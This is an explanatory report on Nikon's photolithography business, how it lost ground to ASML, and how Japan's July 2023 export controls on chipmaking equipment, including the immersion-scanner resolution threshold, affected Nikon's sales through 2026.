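# Nikon's lithography business and Japan's semiconductor export controls on China

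## How Nikon rose and fell as a maker of chip-printing machines, to 2022

Nikon Corporation is a Japanese manufacturer of optical and precision equipment. According to Nikon's *History*, two companies formed it in 1917 by merging their optics and mirror divisions. Most people know it for cameras, but since 1980 it has also sold machines for photolithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. These machines matter to AI policy because large AI models need many advanced chips, and every advanced chip goes through such machines many times. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the most advanced type. ASML and Nikon are the two established makers of the next most advanced type, the immersion scanner, which China's advanced chip production depends on.

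A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that their governments can restrict it. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and computing power it needs. It relies heavily on chokepoints, because a government can license the export of a few hundred very large machines a year far more easily than it can supervise everyone who writes software. Even a small second supplier complicates export controls, because buyers may turn to it when governments restrict the first.

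### How a scanner prints a layer

A factory builds a chip layer by layer. For each patterned layer, a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive film, the photoresist, over the wafer. The wafer then enters the scanner, which locates alignment marks left by earlier layers. A laser sends pulses of ultraviolet light through the mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size, and a projection lens shrinks the image onto the wafer.

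The stepper, an older type of machine, exposes the whole pattern at once. A scanner lights a narrow strip and moves the mask and wafer through it in sync, the mask four times as fast as the wafer. This lets the scanner use only the best part of the lens, according to Chuma (2005) in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*. After scanning one field, typically 26 by 33 millimetres, it shifts the wafer and starts on the next, about a hundred times per wafer. The factory then develops the photoresist, etches the pattern into the material underneath, strips off the remaining photoresist and begins again.

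Chipmakers judge a scanner by its throughput (wafers per hour), its overlay (how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it, in nanometres) and its resolution. A short formula governs the last of these:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern, or roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the photoresist, the design of the mask and the angle of the light. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives 0.25 as the physical limit. With k1 at 0.25, the formula gives the following results.

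| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF scanner | 193 nm | 0.92 | 52 nm |
| Immersion scanner | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV scanner | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| Newest EUV scanner | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Dry ArF and immersion scanners both use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light from an argon fluoride laser, but immersion scanners have a layer of water below the lens. Numerical aperture equals the refractive index of the medium below the lens times the sine of the angle of the outermost rays. A sine never exceeds 1 and the index of air is almost exactly 1, so a dry scanner's aperture cannot exceed about 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* puts the aperture of the company's best immersion machines at 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light improves resolution far more because of its short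 wavelength, but it needs mirrors in a vacuum because glass would absorb it.

Production machines already work close to these limits. Nikon rates its recent dry ArF scanners at 65 nm or finer and its immersion scanners at 38 nm or finer, so lowering k1 further would barely improve resolution.

A chipmaker without EUV can still go below a half-pitch of 36 nm through multiple patterning, which forms a layer's pattern in several steps. Suppose a layer needs parallel lines at a half-pitch of 18 nm. An immersion scanner can't print them all at once, but it can print every second line, because those lines alone have a half-pitch of 36 nm. The factory therefore prints and etches the odd lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the even lines in the gaps. A common variant grows thin films on the sides of the printed lines and uses those films as the finer pattern. A second halving would in principle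 reach 9 nm, slightly finer than a single exposure on a standard EUV machine. Process names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for generations of chips and do not give the size of anything on them, so a factory can reach such a generation with coarser lines than the name suggests.

Printing one pattern in several exposures takes more time and money and causes more defects. In *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es describe how 193 nm light came to need several masks and numerous passes for one finished pattern, and how EUV removes many of those steps. All three work for ASML, which sells the EUV machines, but Nikon's own figures support their account. Its product page, *Precision Equipment Business*, lists the NSR-S635E immersion scanner as processing more than 275 wafers an hour with overlay under 2.1 nm. If a layer takes two exposures, that machine finishes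 about 140 wafers an hour. A 2.1 nm slip between the two sets of lines is more than a tenth of the width of an 18 nm line. The slip narrows one gap and widens the next, and some chips fail. A country that makes advanced chips this way therefore needs more scanners for the same number of working chips. Chipmakers that use EUV still need the older DUV machines, which handle most patterning steps even on a 3 nm chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*.

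### Nikon's rise

Nikon already had two skills that lithography combines, grinding lenses and positioning things very precisely. Shoichiro Yoshida, the engineer who led the development of its first stepper, had spent about fifteen years designing telescopes, spectroscopic instruments and ruling engines, which cut the fine parallel grooves of optical gratings, according to Addison's *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida*. In 1976 a research consortium backed by the Japanese government commissioned a prototype from Nikon, which completed it in 1978. Nikon began selling the commercial version, the NSR-1010G, in 1980. It could print features of 1,000 nm.

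The American firm GCA then held about 90% of the world stepper market. Nikon passed GCA in Japan in 1983 and had become the world's largest maker by 1990 (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003, *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*). Canon, another Japanese camera maker, released its own commercial stepper in 1984. Together, the two companies held roughly 70 to 75% of the market until about 1995.

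Nikon rose partly because of its lenses. Nikon and Canon made their own, which for years were better than those GCA and Hitachi bought from the German firm Carl Zeiss. Chuma counts this among the reasons GCA and Hitachi left the business. Nikon's customers were also nearby. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography* (2019) links Nikon and Canon's dominance to that of Fujitsu, Toshiba, Hitachi and NEC in memory chips. Japanese firms held at least 90% of the market for one generation of memory chip in the 1980s. Nikon had sold 1,000 lithography machines by 1987 and 4,000 by 1995.

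### How ASML overtook it

ASML began in 1984 as an offshoot of the Dutch electronics company Philips. It lost money for years, and in 1990 its market share was under 10%, behind Hitachi's. Chuma and Aoshima give the market shares for the years when this changed.

| Year | Nikon | Canon | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| 1996 | 45% | 27% | 16% |
| 1997 | 43% | 25% | 20% |
| 1998 | 44% | 23% | 23% |
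| 1999 | 35% | 23% | 29% |
| 2000 | 36% | 21% | 30% |
| First half of 2002 | 31% | 20% | 45% |

Part of the last jump came from ASML's purchase of SVGL, an American rival. With SVGL included, ASML's share for 2000 would have been 37%, already higher than Nikon's.

The usual explanation for ASML's victory over Nikon is outsourcing. ASML bought its lenses from Zeiss and its wafer stages from Philips, and handled the overall design and integration itself. Nikon designed and made nearly everything in-house, including most of the optical glass. Taji and Enami (2023) support this explanation, but Chuma and Aoshima, who interviewed people at ASML, Nikon and Canon in 2000 and 2001, had already examined the machine part by part and reached a different conclusion. All three firms bought their lasers mainly from the same American supplier, Cymer, and Japanese chipmakers saw no clear difference between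 the firms' stages. Nikon and Canon had better lenses until the mid-1990s, but lost that lead when new measuring methods let every maker trace and correct lens errors. ASML's machines also needed 20 to 30 days of tuning after assembly to get the parts working together, although Nikon's needed 40 to 60.

On this account, ASML had better access to other people's knowledge. As features shrank below the wavelength of the light, results came to depend on the scanner, the mask and the photoresist together, and no lithography firm made all three. ASML could work on them at IMEC, a Belgian research institute, where a 1999 project on 193 nm light used an ASML machine and brought in staff from Intel, Micron, Texas Instruments and several photoresist makers. Japan had no such meeting place, and Nikon's home customers were secretive. A research executive at Canon recalled that, until the mid-1990s, lithography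 firms "knew almost nothing about what was happening inside the clean room" of a Japanese chipmaker. The evidence on ASML itself is thinner, as it comes from talks with engineers during a factory tour and about two hours with one senior technologist.

The two explanations are probably more alike than they seem. Taji and Enami also found that ASML and its suppliers did not divide knowledge the same way they divided work, which suggests that ASML understood parts it did not make. Chuma later gave the modular design some credit, because clear boundaries within a machine help specialists from different firms see where a fault lies, even when the parts still need weeks of adjustment.

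Some in Japan instead blamed Nikon's customers and expected the decline to pass, but Chuma's analysis of yearly market shares from 1986 to 2003 suggests that weak customers were not the only cause. Nikon's share did rise and fall with Japan's share of the world chip industry. But with Japan's share held constant, Nikon's still fell, and ASML's rose, once DUV machines began to outsell older types. Eighteen yearly figures are too few to establish the cause.

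### Immersion, EUV and the patent suits

Nikon had advanced technology in these years. It describes its 1995 scanner and its 1999 dry ArF scanner as the first in the world, although Chuma dates an ASML scanner with the same light to 1998. The next step was harder to judge. Around 2002 the industry expected to move to 157 nm light, for which there were still no photoresists fit for volume production. Immersion made that move unnecessary, because water shortens the 193 nm light of existing lasers to about 134 nm, which is less than the 157 nm of the new laser without water.

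ASML developed immersion lithography in 2003. The Fab's *Lithography Wars*, an anonymous online history, puts ASML's share of the immersion market at 72% in 2006 and 82% in 2011, with Nikon holding the rest. It says Nikon hesitated because it had already spent so much on 157 nm, though this is hard to check. The delay was short. In 2005 Nikon brought out an immersion scanner for volume production with a numerical aperture of 1.07, and calls it the first scanner to pass 1.0. But a year or two was evidently enough to put Nikon behind, at a time when chipmakers were choosing the machines they would build their factories around.

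Nikon did worse in EUV. *Development of EUV lithography tools at Nikon* (Murakami, Oshino and colleagues, 2008) reports that the company built a full-size test machine and printed 25 nm lines with it. Tom's Hardware dates Nikon's exit to 2008, but the Nikon engineer Takaharu Miura was still reporting new exposures and plans for a production machine after a 2009 conference, so the withdrawal must have come later or in stages. According to KrASIA's late-2020 article *Nikon plans reform to reduce reliance on key customer Intel*, Nikon's management decided that the cost made no economic sense. Nikon's exit left ASML as the only company in EUV.

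Nikon kept its patents and earned money from them. An early round of lawsuits ended in 2004, when ASML agreed to pay $87 million and Zeiss $58 million (ASML, 2004). In April 2017 Nikon sued both companies again, in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. ASML replied that Nikon had not seriously tried to extend the earlier licence (*Nikon sues ASML, Zeiss over immersion lithography*, 2017). The settlement gave Nikon €150 million, and each side agreed to pay the other 0.8% of its immersion scanner sales for ten years (Nikon, 2019). ASML sells far more of these scanners, so most of the royalties go to Nikon.

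### One customer, and the suppliers in 2022

As Japanese chipmakers closed or cut back their factories after 2000, Nikon came to depend on Intel, which had helped it through a bad year in 2002 by buying ¥10 billion of its convertible bonds. By 2020, KrASIA reports, Intel was buying 70 to 90% of Nikon's chipmaking machines, and Nikon's market share was down to 7%. Between April and September of that year Nikon sold nine machines, half as many as a year before. Nikon's investor presentation, *Precision Equipment Business*, is consistent with this dependence, showing that customers other than the "core" one accounted for under 20% of sales of ArF machines over the three years to March 2022. Intel was itself losing ground, and it was buying its EUV scanners from ASML.

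Canon had dropped out of the advanced end of the market. It sold dry ArF scanners in the early 2000s but never an immersion machine. It now sells older types of machine and nanoimprint tools, which press a pattern into the coating with a mould instead of projecting it. In 2022 the makers divided the market as follows.

| Type of machine | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, 13.5 nm | Yes | No | No |
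| Immersion ArF, 193 nm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dry ArF, 193 nm | Yes | Yes | No |
| KrF, 248 nm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| i-line (mercury lamp), 365 nm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row makes Nikon look stronger than it was. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML put its own share of the immersion market at roughly 90% in early 2025. For the year to March 2023, Nikon expected to sell 13 ArF machines, dry and immersion together. A low price does not easily win customers back, because a new scanner has to line up its patterns with layers that an ASML machine has already printed. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) describes this as difficult.

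Nikon developed its best machine, the NSR-S635E, for volume production at the 5 nm generation, though, so on paper it is good enough for advanced chips. Chipmakers have little reason to take on the trouble of switching from ASML unless ASML is barred from supplying them, in which case they have a very strong reason. Dutch export licensing rules do not apply to a factory in Japan.

Nikon was looking for new customers, and in late 2020 it was reportedly offering its machines to chipmakers in China, among others. In February 2023 Nikon (2023) told investors that more than half of that year's ArF machines would go to buyers other than its core North American customer, as it expanded in Japan and elsewhere in Asia. Five months later Japan began to require export licences for Nikon's immersion scanners.

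## Japan's export controls of July 2023

The Japanese controls followed American ones. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Under its equipment rules, suppliers need a licence to send almost anything under US jurisdiction to a Chinese plant that makes sufficiently advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* lists the thresholds: logic chips of the 16 or 14 nm generation or finer with non-planar transistors (which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat), working-memory chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, and flash memory with 128 or more layers.

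The US rules left a gap because no American company makes immersion scanners, and Japanese companies compete with American ones in several other kinds of chipmaking machine. The US therefore asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar restrictions (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). Both agreed in principle after what the South China Morning Post's *Japan restricts chipmaking equipment exports as US seeks to contain China* describes as months of lobbying. The trade publication DIGITIMES dates the deal to late January 2023. The three governments never published its terms.

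The US also had a way to act without its allies' consent. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it claims authority over goods that foreign companies make and sell if the goods contain certain American technology or were made with it. In 2020 the US used the rule to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose factories used American equipment, from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The October 2022 rules applied it to advanced chips for China but not to Japanese or Dutch chipmaking machines.

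The US could have extended its own controls to Japanese and Dutch lithography machines. In July 2023, Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* pointed out that the US could regulate ASML directly because its equipment includes American parts. Nikon may have been exposed in the same way, because around 2000 it bought its lasers mainly from the American firm Cymer. If Tokyo and The Hague wrote their own rules, they could at least decide on the licences themselves. It is hard to tell from outside how much this mattered in the talks.

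The Dutch government announced its plans for export controls in March 2023. Its trade minister spoke of "very specific technologies" and named neither China nor ASML, according to BBC's *US-China chip war*. On 31 March Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which issues the country's export licences, published its own draft controls. It took comments until 29 April and issued the final order on 23 May, which took effect on 23 July.

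### The 23 items

Japan's measure is a list control, a rule that requires a licence for every item meeting a technical description, whoever the buyer is. Japan's export list already had a heading for equipment that makes or tests semiconductors, and a ministerial order specified what fell under it. METI therefore only had to amend the order, not pass a new law. The amendment raised the number of categories from 10 to 33. Baker McKenzie (2023) divides the new categories into six groups.

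| Group | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that wash wafers singly, altering the surface and then drying it |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium, or hard carbon films |
| Annealing | 1 | Vacuum machines that heat metal wiring until it flows and closes its gaps |
| Lithography | 4 | Certain scanners, and accessories for EUV |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide |
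| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

Deposition equipment makes up almost half the list, and it matters for lithography too. A factory without EUV must deposit extra films and do extra etching for multiple patterning, and DIGITIMES expected the machines that deposit hard masks for this purpose to be among the first affected. A Chinese chipmaker with enough immersion scanners could still run short of the other tools that multiple patterning requires.

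The four lithography items are in METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), the order of 23 May. In English they are:

- equipment for manufacturing pellicles, if the pellicles are specially designed for machines that make integrated circuits with EUV light;
- optical exposure machines for wafers, of the step-and-repeat or step-and-scan type, whose light source has a wavelength of 193 nm or more and for which the wavelength in nanometres, times 0.25, divided by the numerical aperture, is 45 or less, except machines that an older item already covers;
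- equipment designed to coat, form into a film, heat or develop photoresist formulated for EUV machines;
- pellicles specially designed for EUV machines.

A pellicle is a thin cover that keeps dust off the mask. Both pellicle items and the photoresist item matter only to a factory with an EUV scanner. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese body that advises exporters, collected comments on the draft in *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023). One commenter saw little point in controlling EUV pellicles, because a pellicle is useless without the machine. The scanner item is the important one for Nikon and for Chinese factories without EUV.

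The July 2023 item uses the resolution formula with k1 at the physical limit of 0.25. The older item, which CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (2026) reproduces, covers every scanner with a wavelength under 193 nm, including every EUV scanner. For wavelengths of 193 nm or more, it has the same limit of 45 nm but uses a factor of 0.35. With that factor, even the best immersion scanner has a calculated resolution of 50 nm and is not controlled. It would need a numerical aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nm, which is impossible with water. METI brought immersion scanners under control by using 0.25 instead of 0.35 in the new item.

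### Which Nikon machines need a licence

The NSR-S635E, Nikon's best machine in 2023, needs an export licence. It is an optical step-and-scan machine with a wavelength of 193 nm, so it meets the first two conditions. Its numerical aperture is 1.35, and multiplying the wavelength by 0.25 and dividing by the aperture gives 35.7 nm, well under 45 nm.

The earlier NSR-S631E and the later NSR-S636E also need an export license. Nikon rates the resolution of its immersion scanners at 38 nm or finer. The controls calculate resolution using the minimum k1, so the result for both scanners must be 38 nm or less, which is within the controlled range whatever their exact apertures.

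A dry ArF scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.92 scores 52.4 and needs no licence under this item. Better lenses would not change that, because even an aperture of about 1, the limit for dry scanners, gives a score of 48. The minimum score is 62 for KrF scanners, which use a wavelength of 248 nm, and 91 for i-line steppers, which use 365 nm.

| Nikon machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Result (limit: 45) | Licence under the scanner item |
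|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR-S635E, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 | Yes |
| NSR-S631E and S636E, immersion | 193 nm | At least 1.27 | 38 or less | Yes |
| Dry ArF scanner | 193 nm | 0.92 | 52.4 | No |
| KrF scanner | 248 nm | Below 1 | Above 62 | No |
| i-line stepper | 365 nm | Below 1 | Above 91 | No |

Early press reports simplified the rule. *Japan introduces chip-making equipment export controls* (2023) reported in April that the restrictions included all immersion machines. That was true of the immersion scanners Nikon was then making, but the legal text does not mention water and covers 193 nm machines with an aperture of about 1.072 or more. Nikon's first immersion scanner for volume production, from 2005, had an aperture of 1.07, which gives 45.1 in the rule's formula. If that aperture figure is exact, the machine falls just outside the rule, which could matter for second-hand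 sales.

Since 8 September 2024, the item has applied only to scanners that also have an overlay of 2.4 nm or less when the same machine prints both layers, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024). Abachy's *Nikon Corporation*, an entry in an equipment directory, lists the S635E at 1.5 nm or less on this measure, so it still needs a licence. Its successor, the S636E, and the S631E, one model older, almost certainly need one too. The change mainly exempts old or less accurate immersion scanners.

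The control list still does not cover dry scanners, although two rounds of patterning could in principle reduce the half-pitch of a dry ArF machine from 52 nm to 26 nm.

### How METI licenses exports

The licence requirement applies to exports to every country, but the procedure depends on the destination. Exporters normally need an individual licence for each shipment, but METI also issues bulk licences, and Nakagawa and colleagues describe three relevant kinds. A general bulk licence covers less sensitive exports to the most trusted countries, including the US. A special general bulk licence is somewhat broader, but the exporter must run its own compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers repeated sales to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing relationship.

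Under the rules for the new items, Nikon can ship an S635E to Intel in the US under a bulk licence. To ship the same machine to a Chinese chipmaker, it needs an individual licence unless METI has already approved a continuing relationship with that customer. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported only that exports to China would need individual permits, while 42 countries and regions would have an easier procedure. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) explains the figure of 42. METI started with the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree common lists of sensitive exports, then removed Russia and Japan and added Taiwan and Singapore.

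METI then judges whether the buyer might put the equipment to military use. Minister Yasutoshi Nishimura called the measure "not an export ban but a control" in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), and said that exports would go ahead as usual where METI found no such risk. A government official told Reuters that Japan, unlike the US, would not start from a presumption of denial and would allow exports whenever possible. The thresholds therefore determine only which sales METI examines, and METI could approve or refuse most scanners for China under the same text, depending on how strictly it judges the risk.

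### The Japanese, Dutch and US rules compared

The Dutch rules came into force in September 2023. Like the Japanese ones, they list particular machines and don't name any country. The American rules also depend on who the buyer is and what the buyer makes.

| | Japan | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | September 2023 | October 2022 |
| Basis | List of machines | List of machines | List of machines, plus the kind of chip the factory makes |
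| Scanner limit, besides the resolution figure of 45 | No overlay limit at first; 2.4 nm from September 2024 | Overlay of 1.5 nm; 2.4 nm from September 2024 | No separate limit for immersion scanners at first; overlay of 2.4 nm from October 2023 |
| Resale from a third country | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Needs a US licence |
| Named buyers | None in the order | None in the order | Yes, on the Entity List |
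| Servicing | Licences for listed parts, software and technology | Licences for listed parts, software and technology | The same, plus limits on work by Americans |
| Sales to advanced Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Case by case | Presumption of denial |

Japanese and US export controls differ on resale. The US claims authority over a foreign company that buys a machine and later resells it, but METI has no such general authority. METI can reduce this difference by granting a licence on condition that the buyer promises not to pass the machine on.

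Japan's controls affect servicing because the list covers parts and accessories as well as whole machines, and METI also controls software for operating the newly listed items. The US had gone further in 2022, requiring its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese factory, even when the equipment was foreign. Kevin Wolf, a Washington trade lawyer, told Reuters that the US still restricted items and services that the other two countries did not.

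For its first year, Japan's control on scanners was stricter than the Dutch one because it had no overlay limit. The Dutch control covered only immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, so ASML needed licences for the NXT:2000i and later models but not for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. A Nikon immersion scanner with the same overlay as those older machines would have needed a licence from METI. Japanese exporters had anticipated this. In April 2023 CISTEC asked METI to add an overlay limit, with a view to a future international agreement, but METI issued the order without one.

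In October 2023 the US began requiring US licences for sales of the two ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, on the basis of the machines' American content. In September 2024 the Netherlands brought both models under its own licensing, and Japan adopted the 2.4 nm limit the next day. METI says it made the revision to keep a level playing field after considering the latest controls of the countries concerned. The three governments took almost two years from the first US rules to agree on which immersion scanners to control.

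That agreement also gave Japan and the Netherlands some protection. When the US extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries and others whose controls it considered comparable.

### The dispute over purpose

At the press conference on 31 March 2023, a reporter asked Nishimura whether the measure was aimed at China. He answered that Japan did not "have any particular country in mind" and was not trying to follow the American measure of October 2022, which had different content. He said China was one of about 160 countries without access to general licences. CSIS, an American think tank that translated the rules, likewise stresses in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that they apply regardless of destination.

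Journalists mostly did not accept this. In *Japan restricts chipmaking equipment exports as it aligns with US China curbs*, Kelly and Uranaka (2023) reported for Reuters that Japan was aligning its controls with a US effort to limit China's chipmaking. Jiji Press wrote in its headline that METI had exports to China in mind.

The reporters have the stronger argument about China. Few of the other countries outside the bulk-licence system have factories that could use an immersion scanner, and the reporter who questioned Nishimura put China's share of Japan's chip-equipment exports at around 30%. Nishimura also acknowledged exchanging opinions with the US and the Netherlands and taking other countries' recent controls into account.

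Nishimura was largely right about the content of the controls, though. CISTEC calculated that one of Japan's deposition items covered at least 95% of the US deposition entry, and that Japan's other deposition items went beyond that entry. By July, Reuters was reporting that the US planned to update its rules partly to match the broader Japanese list, so each country evidently influenced the other's controls.

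The neutral wording also reflected a disagreement about method. The US announcement of October 2022 had mentioned China 20 times. One Japanese ministry official told Reuters of an "odd discomfort" with this approach, since "all you need to do is control the item". Another feared that singling out China would provoke retaliation, perhaps a ban on Japanese electric cars. Japan hoped to add the new items to the Wassenaar list, which would have given the controls a wider basis than a deal among three countries. But Wassenaar decisions must be unanimous and Russia is a member, so James Lewis, a former US official, called that route "next to hopeless".

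After the final order appeared in May, China's commerce ministry said the rules would seriously damage Chinese and Japanese companies and trade between the two countries, and would disrupt the structure of the global chip industry, according to Chinascope's summary of Chinese media. Nishimura expected the effect on Japanese companies to be limited. Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric, which both make deposition machines, told Reuters they expected a limited effect on their own businesses. Nikon did not respond to Reuters' questions.

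### Changes to the rules up to 2026

In the September 2024 revision, METI adjusted the scanner item and widened several deposition items, for example by adding machines that plate cobalt without an electric current. It also added new subjects, including quantum computers and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, which succeed the non-planar transistors in the US rules of 2022.

By April 2026, according to CISTEC, the list had two more lithography items. One covers imprint machines with an overlay of 4.0 nm or less, which concerns Canon more than Nikon. The other covers equipment for upgrading immersion scanners. It applies to upgrades that bring a machine within both scanner limits, 45 nm for resolution and 2.4 nm for overlay, and to anything designed to raise the hourly output of an already controlled scanner by an average of 1% or more. A chipmaker that relies on multiple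 patterning and cannot buy another scanner would want more wafers from the ones it has.

Parts of the list now resemble the American one. In a May 2026 guide to an item on wafer-inspection equipment, CISTEC (2026) prints a US entry beside the Japanese one for reference, but warns that the two may not match. A revision in force since 14 February 2026, described in METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025), added three types of goods to the list, none of them chipmaking machines.

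METI also tightened its catch-all rules, which can require a licence for goods that are not on the control list when there is a risk of military use. METI's *外国為替令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025) sets out changes in force since 9 October 2025, including measures against buyers who route goods through trusted countries. According to CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025), the reform also introduced a list of foreign users of concern for conventional weapons. Japan had long kept such a list for weapons of mass destruction. A dry ArF scanner is still not on the control list, but Nikon could now need a licence to sell one where there is a risk of military use.

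## What happened to Nikon and to Japan's trade with China, 2023 to 2026

Nikon sold more immersion scanners in the year the controls took effect than in the year before, but two years later it sold none. The table shows its unit sales, including refurbished machines, from the annual results it published in May (Nikon, 2026).

| Year to March | Immersion ArF | Dry ArF | KrF | i-line and other | Total |
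|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 | 46 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 28 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 27 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 29 |

Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly* reports that Nikon sold 11 ArF machines in the year to March 2024. That figure covers only immersion scanners, and Nikon also sold eight dry ArF scanners.

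Nikon postponed the sale of three immersion scanners from the year to March 2026 to the following year, according to its *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025). Nikon said its outlook for the following year also included other machines under negotiation. Its May 2026 forecast was still for only three, so those negotiations had apparently added no more by then.

These machines belong to Nikon's precision equipment division, which also makes lithography machines for flat-panel displays. The division's sales fell 17% in the year to March 2026, to ¥167.2 billion, and it made an operating loss of ¥4.5 billion. Nikon sold fewer ArF scanners that year and fewer display machines (32, down from 38).

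The company as a whole lost ¥86.0 billion, its largest loss ever, mostly because of metal 3D printing. In 2023 Nikon took over SLM Solutions, a German maker of metal 3D printers, expecting the market to grow by more than 20% a year. Growth slowed, Chinese competitors appeared, and Nikon wrote down the business by ¥90.6 billion. The division that makes the printers had an operating loss of ¥106.2 billion. Without one-off charges, precision equipment would have made a profit of ¥4.7 billion.

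Nikon's results have since improved. Its profit for the half-year to September 2026 was ¥10.7 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Nikon Corporation H1 Profit Rises* (2026). A week before, Nikon's *Notice Regarding the Revision of the Consolidated Financial Forecast* (2026) had credited higher service revenue in precision equipment, US tariff refunds and lower spending. Service revenue comes from machines that customers already own, so it does not indicate new scanner orders.

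### How much the controls explain

Nikon's combined sales of dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines, which need no licence under the scanner item, fell from 41 in the year to March 2023 to 27 in the year to March 2026. If the controls had caused the overall decline, these sales should have held steady while sales of immersion scanners fell, or even risen as Chinese factories bought what they could still get without a licence. Nikon's sales of display machines, also outside that item, went from 29 to 16, then to 38 and 32, so large swings are normal in this business.

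The timing also fits poorly. Nikon sold only four chipmaking machines of any type between April and June 2023, so it must have sold at least seven of that year's eleven immersion scanners after June. The controls began on 23 July. Customers may have ordered some of those machines before then, but Nikon still sold an average of nearly five immersion scanners a year over the three years to March 2026, compared with four in the last year before the controls.

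Equipment sales to China would be a better test, but Nikon breaks down revenue by region only for the whole company, including cameras. China provided 17% of total revenue in the half-year to September 2025, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Q2 financial results* (2025). For the full year to March 2026, its share was apparently about 18%, down from 20% the year before. That means revenue from China fell by roughly 17% in yen. Nikon also reported a slowdown in the Chinese market for full-frame cameras, so the fall is weak evidence that the controls had an effect.

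Intel's cutbacks explain more. TrendForce's *Nikon Targets Panel Packaging With New Lithography System Set for FY27 Launch* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Intel once placed up to 80% of Nikon's ArF orders, and that sales stalled as Intel struggled. In its plan for fiscal 2026 to 2030, Nikon (2026) likewise reports that business with its "core US customer" shrank substantially, while business in Japan and elsewhere in Asia grew.

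Nikon's precision equipment business earned ¥92 billion less in operating profit than planned over the four years to March 2026. Nikon attributes the shortfall to declining sales of its largest display machines and to not finding enough other business to replace its core chipmaking customer's orders. Its income from servicing that customer's machines also fell far short of projections. Sales of new chipmaking machines dropped from 11 to four in the half-year to September 2024, which management blamed on customers' investment cuts and postponed installations.

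Nikon does not list export controls among the causes. This isn't conclusive, because Nikon needs METI's licences and so has a reason not to complain in public. ASML's sales also suggest the controls were not the main cause. Dutch rules restrict its immersion scanners in much the same way, yet it shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) says ASML then had a record quarter, with customers eager to secure orders as far ahead as 2030. *凋落「ニコン」が縮小均衡路線* (2026), in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, describes Nikon as the one scanner maker that has failed to benefit from the AI boom.

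The controls may still have prevented Nikon from making new sales in China. Chinese chipmakers that could not get ASML's best immersion machines were natural customers for Nikon's, but the licence requirement made those sales harder. The controls therefore probably limited Nikon's growth more than they shrank its existing business.

### Why chipmakers rarely change supplier

A new scanner has to work with the machines a factory already has. Every lens distorts the image slightly, and every wafer stage has small errors in how it moves. If one machine prints two layers, both have much the same errors and still line up. But if one maker's scanner shifts a corner of the chip 2 nm to the left and another maker's shifts it 2 nm to the right, the layers are misaligned by 4 nm, which is too much for the finest patterns. Engineers can measure and correct many of these differences, but they have to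 do it for each combination of machines and layers.

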